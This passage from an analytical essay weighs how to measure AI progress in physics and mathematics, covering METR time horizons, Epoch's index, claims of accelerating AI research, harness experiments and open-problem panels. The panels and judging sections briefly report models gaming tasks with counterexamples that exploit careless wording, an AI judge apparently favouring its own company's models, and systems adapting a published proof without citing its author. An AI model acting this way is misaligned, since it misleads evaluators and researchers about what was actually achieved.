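A paper from 25 November shows how hard it is to judge a theory without such data. In it, a young Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI presented a way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, after working on it with GPT-6 Astra for months. The conversations used about 400 million tokens, more than ten times as many as Schwartz's December project. OpenAI executives publicly congratulated the author, but other physicists soon objected that the paper assumes or postpones the hardest steps, including the proof that the theory has the symmetries of general relativity. These objections may turn out to be wrong, but experts will have to argue them out one by one, whereas Lean settled the logic of the Riemann proof in a day.

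This has not deterred some people at AI companies. One OpenAI researcher asked publicly whether someone would solve quantum gravity within 12 months. A model might well produce a consistent theory by then, which would be a remarkable mathematical achievement, but physicists would still need a measurement to show that the theory is true.

AI could make some measurements easier. Mu2e, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, will look for muons that turn into electrons, an extremely rare process. The team has to decide how strong to make the magnetic fields, how long to keep them on and where to put the target. In Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026), Sarah Demers, a Yale physicist on the team, says that tuning such a machine can feel "more of an art than a science" and calls AI's help with it "a godsend". She doesn't want AI in the rest of her work and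 has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT.

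## How fast is the rise, and can a rate be measured?

"Student to expert in nine months" doesn't give a measurable rate, because the difference between student and expert has no unit. As with Schwartz's forecast, nobody knows whether the steps between levels are equal, and part of the difference comes from the change of task.

Two results are also too few to show the shape of the curve. If we number the rungs of the ladder from one to five, Claude was on rung 2 in December and rung 4 the following September. A straight line through those points puts it on rung 6 nine months later, and steady doubling puts it on rung 8, both past the top of the ladder. A curve that goes flat after September fits the two results just as well.

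The loop record provides numbers, but it mostly reflects the methods of one small field. AI has added only one result to it, which the Beijing group soon surpassed with its own method. Each additional loop multiplies the number of terms by about 18, so the added work is not the same for each loop.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

As in the 60-step project, if a model gets each step right with probability p and nobody catches its mistakes, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Over 100 steps, its chance of success is 0.6 percent if p is 0.95 and 37 percent if p is 0.99.

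| Success per step | Chance over 10 steps | Chance over 100 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 97% | 74% | 4.8% | 23 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |

Each row is one percentage point better than the row above. On the ten-step task, the improvement looks gradual. A physicist who tried the first three versions on the 100-step task would see them fail almost every time, and might well call the last version a breakthrough.

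Correcting errors raises a model's chance of success as much as avoiding them does. If a model gets 5 percent of steps wrong but corrects four out of five of those errors, only 1 percent of steps stay wrong. It then has a 37 percent chance of getting 100 steps right, even though it is no better at calculating. An unchanged model can therefore show a similar jump on a task that is easier to check, like the nine-loop calculation.

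Real errors aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the shape of the curve.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures something similar to the table's last column, but in hours of human work. Its measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

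P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off with length. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of tasks at a quarter of that length.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself, so we can't infer Claude's horizon from the days it spent on the nine-loop calculation. A model succeeds on average about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

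The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and possibly every four months from 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The newest models' horizons are harder to estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the December project, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. These estimates imply a doubling every two months, but the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a doubling every three weeks.

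In January, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered the forecast much too conservative.

The range is wide because METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models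 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check of the statistics, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If people really need twice as long for every task, every model's horizon doubles, so the ratio between any two models stays the same and so does the doubling time. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the doubling time more. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

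A more basic problem is that some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons would rise faster as models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range, even if the models were improving at a constant rate.

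METR's original tasks were also tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on internal tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

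Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring how long humans take. METR's professionals start without any background on a task, so they take longer than employees who already know the code. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Neither seems likely to explain a factor of 133 unless models are also much worse at messy work.

### Epoch AI's capability index

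Epoch AI's index puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them.

Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points per year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Earlier models without reasoning training had gained 6 points per year. The analysis uses data up to 1 September 2026, and its highest score is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5.

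Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025, and Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher six and a half months later, so Anthropic's best public model improved at a rate of about 23 points a year. But Opus 4.5 was more than four points below the trend for the best models when it came out, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and Fable 5, the best score rose at only about 15 points a year. Some of the improvement between the two Claude models was therefore Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Catching up doesn't account for the jump in physics, though, since GPT-5.2 also failed when Schwartz asked for the whole C-parameter paper in one prompt.

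The index has no natural unit, so a 10-point gain at the top may not represent the same gain in ability as 10 points lower down. It also depends on which benchmarks exist. In an earlier report on the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies hadn't focused their recent training on that kind of work, which may explain the result. If so, the index partly reflects what companies choose to train for.

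### The falling cost of a score

Progress can also be measured by how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, in less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

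That is a 750-fold drop, or at least 80-fold a year. The gap between 80 and 13 suggests that the rate depends heavily on which test and score one picks.

The price of reaching a given score has a proper unit, but it can be tracked only once some model can reach that score. In December 2025, for example, no model could produce a C-parameter paper from a single prompt, so it had no price. Price depends on competition and profit margins as well as technology.

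Lower prices can still make harder problems solvable when there is a reliable check. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If the price falls 13-fold, the money that paid for one attempt pays for 13, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49.

For a problem like the C-parameter, someone would still have had to read 13 drafts to find the right one, if there was one.

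### Pretraining loss

Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of 50 percent every time, L is 0.69, and at 60 percent it is 0.51. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e to the power L, so log-perplexity is the same as loss.

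Unlike a benchmark, loss has no maximum score, and it depends on the choice of text rather than the choice of problems. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

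One weakness of loss as a measure is that it leaves out the later stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code through repeated attempts and feedback. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. At Epoch's current rate, that 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress.

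The sudden change in February may also have a simple explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. On this account, the line is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and it will flatten. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

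### Has progress accelerated?

The strongest claim of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

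Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

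| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months, possibly from 2024 | 1.75 times as fast |
| Epoch's index, best models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year, from September 2024 | 2.3 times |
| WeirdML V2 | Steady | Steady | None |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | Rate since October 2025 | About 2 times |
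| Loss of OpenAI's models | 0.022 a year | 0.156 a year, from February 2026 | 7 times |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Steady | Steady | None significant |

OpenAI and Anthropic accelerated at different times, whereas we'd expect companies to accelerate at about the same time if AI-assisted research were speeding up the whole field. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. OpenAI's models doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled theirs in late 2025, but the best models overall sped up only once. Anthropic may have benefited from the same training methods a year later.

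This fits the index scores of the Claude models well without assuming a new cause. It doesn't rule out METR's view, because METR saw evidence that the public hasn't seen.

The loss data and the indices also disagree about February 2026, when loss shows a sharp break but Epoch's index and a similar one from METR do not. In a note on 5 December, METR hypothesised that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could predict text much better without scoring much better after a long chain of reasoning. METR had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

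DeepMind's position has since become less clear. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant models newer than those in the October report. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

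The rate of progress affects how surprising the physics results are. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, the nine months between the two results brought as much progress as 18 months at the earlier rate. The low and high ends of METR's range give about 12 and 27 months.

### Do these measures predict success in physics?

Epoch's index does fairly well on short physics problems. Four of its models also have scores on the corrected version of CritPt from the Yale-led audit:

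| Model | Epoch's index | Corrected CritPt score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 54.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 78.2% |

The top two models are in the wrong order, but their index scores are well within each other's margins of error. Extending the pattern down to an index score of 150.0 gives about 35 to 40 percent for Opus 4.5, which nobody tested on the corrected questions. This is a rough guess from four models, and probably a little low, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work without tools. If it is roughly right, Anthropic's models about doubled their score on junior-PhD-level problems between November and June, which is a large improvement but much smaller than a move from student to expert.

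The time horizon is a worse guide to whole projects. Schwartz thought the C-parameter paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or roughly 500 to 800 working hours. If Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and b = 1, METR's curve would give it less than a 1 percent chance of completing a 600-hour task. That prediction holds so far, since Opus 4.5 did need close supervision.

Naam's figure for the best models in September, 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability, corresponds to about 107 hours at 50 percent, again with b = 1. If the nine-loop calculation would have taken a person 1,000 hours, the curve gives the models about a 10 percent chance of completing it. One success doesn't refute the curve, but nobody would have expected that success from the horizon alone.

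The length of task that AI can handle seems to depend more on the type of task than on months of general progress. GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of physics problems that take a leading specialist up to a day, while OpenAI's models were 80 percent reliable only on internal company tasks of up to about 12 minutes. An eight-hour working day is 40 times as long as 12 minutes. That is a little over five doublings, which would take almost two years at one doubling every four months.

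Loss is even less directly related to physics, because OpenAI measured it on its own code. A mathematics score may be a better guide to progress in physics. Some physicists estimate that AI in physics runs 6 to 12 months behind AI in mathematics, according to Ren, who suspects that the lag is shorter for calculations. The tests support this, since TheoPhysEval neared saturation only about a month after the hardest tier of FrontierMath did.

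### Hours of guidance, cost per result and number of papers

The physics cases suggest two scales with real units. One is the number of hours of expert guidance that a result needs, which was 50 to 60 in December and apparently close to zero in September. Once the number reaches zero, it can measure further progress only on harder tasks, which brings back the problem of comparing tasks.

Experts can also end up spending less time guiding a calculation and more time checking it. Dixon spent two weeks checking the nine-loop result. If he had worked on nothing else, that would have been about 80 hours, more than Schwartz spent on the whole December project. The work was different, since Schwartz was fixing a wrong calculation and Dixon was confirming a correct one. Still, counting only the guidance given during the run overstates the expert time saved.

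The other scale is cost per result. The nine-loop calculation cost $1,000 to $2,000 for each route. At an assumed $100 an hour, Schwartz's supervision alone was worth $5,000 to $6,000. So the September result may well have been cheaper, even though it required far more computing. To measure a rate, we'd need the cost of the same result at two dates, but we have only one date for each project.

A low cost per result doesn't mean high capability either. In TheoPhysEval with web search, GPT-6 Astra cost about $2.38 per solved problem and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about $1.39, but DeepSeek solved only 27 of the 50 problems. DeepSeek is better value if a physicist can identify its correct answers at little cost. Otherwise, the physicist pays for a set of answers that is almost half wrong without knowing which ones are right.

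Papers are easier to count, but their number measures how much researchers use AI, not how capable it is. If a tenth of the authors in theoretical high-energy physics had produced four times as many papers in 2026, and everyone else had carried on as before, that alone would explain the 30 percent rise. Those authors wouldn't have needed a better model than the year before. They could have started using one, or used it much more, like Andreas Karch, who told Kagan-Kans that his agents now run around the clock.

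## What evidence would separate general progress from well-suited tasks?

Most evidence that AI can solve open problems has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions", as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). For the two physics results, a controlled experiment would mean running both kinds of task again, with each model in each harness.

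The C-parameter would no longer be a fair test. Schwartz's finished paper has been public since January 2026, so Fable 5.1's training data may include the correct jet functions. A specialist would have to supply an unpublished problem of the same kind, where a formula from an earlier paper no longer applies and the prompt doesn't mention that. The nine-loop answer is public too, but both models were released before it was published, so cutting off web access should be enough.

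Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Run | If the model matters most | If the harness matters most | If the task matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 on nine loops, in Claude Code | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Opus 4.5 on nine loops, in Claude Science | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fable 5.1 on nine loops, in Claude Code | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Fable 5.1 on the new problem, in Claude Code | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
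| Fable 5.1 on the new problem, in Claude Science | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Claude Code would have to be the December 2025 version. Real results would probably be less tidy, so each combination needs many runs.

### A worked example

Suppose each combination attempts the nine-loop calculation 20 times, with these invented success rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
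| New model | 50% | 90% |

The new model adds 40 points in the old harness and 60 in the new one, or 50 on average. The new harness adds 20 points with the old model and 40 with the new one, or 30 on average. The two averages add up to the full 80-point rise, from 10 to 90 percent. The new harness adds 20 more points with the new model than with the old one, which statisticians call an interaction. From the 10 and the 90 alone, which is the kind of evidence we have for December and September, we couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the harness.

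With 20 runs per combination, the standard error is about 9 points for the model's effect and the harness's effect, but 18 points for their interaction, so the experiment would show that both matter but not that they reinforce each other. At $1,000 to $2,000 a run, the 80 runs would cost $80,000 to $160,000, assuming the old model costs about as much to run as the new one.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of AI on medical tasks, uses the same idea to split the variation in scores into four parts: model, harness, interaction and differences between repeated runs. It defines the harness share as the part due to the harness and the interaction together. In the example, each model is 25 points from the overall average, each harness is 15 points from it, and the interaction shifts each cell by 5. Leaving out differences between repeated runs, the harness share is

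(15² + 5²) / (25² + 15² + 5²) ≈ 0.29.

### What harness experiments have found

Researchers have run many such comparisons outside physics, mostly on coding, and the results conflict. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard and found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the choice of model. On one set of scientific coding tasks, a harness that had models debug their own code made them consistently cheaper and more accurate.

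But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that none of three widely used harnesses led on average across seven models. Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared AI companies' own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private coding tasks and found no detectable average advantage for either.

The difference may come from which harnesses the studies compared. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared a harness built for one benchmark with a single general-purpose one, while the other two studies compared general coding tools. Claude Science is built for scientific work, so its effect could well be larger than that of switching between coding tools.

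It's also unclear whether better models depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a looser pass mark, the stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses, but this pattern disappeared when only full marks counted. Full marks are the better comparison for research calculations, because a nine-loop amplitude with one wrong coefficient is wrong.

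### Problems chosen in advance

Even a perfect re-run would cover only two kinds of calculation. To find out about the rest of physics, outside specialists would have to choose a panel of unsolved problems, publish the list before anyone tries them, and report every attempt. That would also fix the missing failure counts. They could sort the problems by the two features that seem to matter most:

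| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known method | The next loop in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills | A resummation like the C-parameter |
| No known method | A conjecture written in Lean | A new principle for quantum gravity |

If the recent successes mostly reflect well-suited tasks, newer models should improve in the left-hand column and barely improve in the right-hand one. General progress should raise success in all four cells, though at different rates.

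The closest precedent is First Proof, a series of mathematics tests. In February 2026, mathematicians posted ten problems they had solved but not published, along with encrypted answers (*First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try them for a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the AI systems collectively solved at least six, but it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had guided them. Anthropic pointed out that one of OpenAI's prompts named a technique for the model to use: "Try using a BSS barrier type argument".

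The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves, giving four systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no further input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Thirty specialists refereed the anonymised solutions, and seven of the problems received at least one passing grade.

The contributors had also written down in advance how hard each problem was. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, adapted one problem from his own 2025 theorem about paper Möbius bands. He expected a good graduate student who knew that proof to solve it fairly quickly, and said that anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof, and two of them didn't cite him. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks at a third of his working time. But one system solved a problem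 on random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, using a different approach from theirs. The time people needed for a problem didn't reliably predict whether AI could solve it. A closely related published proof helped a lot, but wasn't always necessary.

In October, the organisers tested five systems on ten more problems. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and that ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness built mainly around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each had gained two since June, which gives almost a real version of the two-by-two table:

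| | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 | 9 |

Newer models appear to have added two problems to the score and the harness two more, but the problems were different and ProofCouncil had also switched to newer Claude models. With ten problems, a difference of two could easily be luck. The count is also debatable, since Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best June result at "six or seven".

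The October round also tested whether systems could detect their own errors, Opus 4.5's main weakness in December. A wrong proof could lose points, while declining to answer scored zero. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A physics panel could score answers the same way.

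### Panels of unsolved problems

First Proof's problems all have known solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, instead chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none, including Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached nine loops. We'd expect this if the nine-loop result depended heavily on having a recipe, although a model could also fail because it found an argument but couldn't translate it into Lean.

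In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the conjectures. It disproved one of the original two in all six attempts and proved the other in all four. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after a total of 172 attempts. Success clearly depended more on the problem than on luck in a particular run.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, and OpenAI's models proposed proofs or counterexamples for 125 of them. Another copy of the model accepted 84 percent of these, but no specialists checked them, and some of the counterexamples merely exploited careless wording. Even so, the contrast between 3 percent and roughly 60 percent shows how much the result can depend on the choice of problems. A physics panel should include both a random sample and a set that specialists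 consider important.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a panel in physics. It collects 82 open problems from the literature, 36 of them in physics, and reports results for all seven systems tested. Astra solved 14 percent on average, according to four AI judges. In one success, it showed that the error in Linus Pauling's old estimate of the entropy of systems such as ice shrinks as each site gains more neighbours, however large the system is. Other models had proved only special cases.

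The main weakness is the judging. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both OpenAI models higher success rates than any other judge did, and gave all five models from other companies lower ones. This may reflect stricter judging that recognised better work, or a bias toward answers that resembled its own. Li and colleagues also chose problems whose solutions are comparatively easy to check, so their panel provides little evidence about the right-hand column.

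### A log of human guidance

In an informal round last summer, First Proof asked participants for a complete transcript and a record of the computing they used. That is a good minimum for disclosure. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published prompts for only ten of its October mathematics results.

A transcript alone isn't enough, because few people would read one as long as the December project's. A one-page form could make projects easier to compare:

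| Entry | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science in the opening prompt | The quantity, the accuracy and some checks | The amplitude and the loop number |
| Scientific interventions | Many, but nobody published a count | None reported |
| Who found the main errors | Mostly Schwartz | Presumably Claude |
| Abandoned runs | Single-prompt attempts with several models | Not stated |
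| Material open to outsiders | Some task summaries, a draft and the paper | The result files |

Counting messages would still be misleading, because Schwartz's prompt about the jet functions and Sumner's "believe in yourself" would each count as one. The form should therefore record whether each message encouraged the model, told it to check again, named a method or test, located an error, or supplied the correction. Someone outside the project should classify the messages.

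The entry on who found the errors also suggests an experiment that would take less work than repeating a two-week project. Specialists could collect unpublished drafts with errors they have already found, mix in some correct ones, and ask old and new models to review them. If judgement has improved generally, newer models should find more of the errors, even those no program can expose, without raising more false alarms. If they improve only on errors that show up when they run code, that would support the explanation that the tasks suited the models.

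Other groups could also repeat the nine-loop run. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds only 5 percent of the time would have a one in 20 chance of that result, while a model would need a success rate of about 74 percent to have the same chance of succeeding in ten out of ten attempts. Ten runs of one route would cost $10,000 to $20,000. Since the original answer is public, a better target would be the full nine-loop function for the NMHV amplitude, most of which could be checked against the Beijing group's symbol.

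### The remaining amplitude challenges

Von Hippel's post on 4gravitons named other targets too, and they differ in how much we could learn from them.

The most ambitious of these questions is whether N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops. A convincing answer would impress specialists, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the method, the computing or the checking. Because the answer is yes or no, a model would also have a fair chance of guessing it correctly, so specialists would have to verify the whole calculation.

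Thomas Gehrmann told the Amplitudes 2026 conference that predictions accurate to 1 percent for the Large Hadron Collider will probably require three loops. According to the conference notes on 4gravitons, researchers are working on three-loop collisions with five particles, but so far in a simplified version without masses. Going one loop further would show that Claude's skill carries over from a highly symmetric theory to one that describes real collisions. But physicists already have general methods and a growing range of software for this work, so the calculation would resemble the September task in the way that matters most here.

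Gravitational-wave physics looks like the most informative target. Physicists use amplitudes to predict the signals from pairs of black holes, and have reached about four loops. Zvi Bern told the same conference that parts of the current frontier were stuck on integrals that public programs can't handle, so a model would have to extend the method as well as carry it out. Physicists could still easily check a proposed formula for an integral against numerical values, as Schwartz does with BootLoops. Because the task would keep the September task's easy checking without its ready-made method, even a failure would be informative. Bern also reported good progress with new integration techniques, so any AI success should come with a record of which programs it used.

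None of these targets would show whether a model can notice a wrong assumption that no easy check reveals. Testing for this still requires something like the new resummation problem.

### Practical limits

Panels of open conjectures quickly become less useful for comparing models. By 29 October, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved. Later models may learn published solutions in training, so Epoch AI suggests comparing all models on the remaining conjectures, which are likely to be harder. A model that could solve 20 of the original 68, including those 17, would score 29 percent on the full list but 6 percent on the remaining 51.

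Referees are also scarce. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of First Proof's June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A physics panel with 50 problems, five systems and two referees per solution would need 500 referee reports, plus 100 for each new system.

Companies also retire old models, and outsiders can then no longer re-run them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep them, but the one in First Proof's October round solved nothing. Running every new model on the same panel at release and storing the full output would let specialists grade it later.

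Open-ended work has no agreed grade. When Li and colleagues' judges assessed whether unfinished attempts by the model Qwen3.8-Max had made substantive progress, the share they said had done so ranged from 60 to 91 percent, depending on the judge. The First Proof organisers say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures. Specialists could rank research proposals without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, but it might take years to learn whether their rankings were good.

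### Results that would change minds

Anyone who attributes the improvement to well-suited tasks would have reason to reconsider if Fable 5.1, in the December version of Claude Code, usually noticed without a hint that a published formula doesn't apply, and Opus 4.5 almost never did. Steady improvement on panel problems that take a lot of work to check would be even stronger evidence, because it would cover more than one kind of mistake.

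If Opus 4.5 reached nine loops in, say, a quarter of its runs with the September prompt, that would weaken the case for crediting a better model. The ability would already have existed in November 2025, and people would only have needed to try it on the right problem. If Opus 4.5 managed this only in Claude Science, much of the improvement would be due to the harness. Flat scores over several generations of models on problems whose answers are hard to check would also be evidence against general progress, even if those models proved many open conjectures in Lean.

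If Opus 4.5 failed at nine loops every time and Fable 5.1 usually succeeded in the same harness, the models must have improved at that calculation. People who attribute the success to a well-suited task could accept this and still doubt that the improvement extends to problems without a known procedure.
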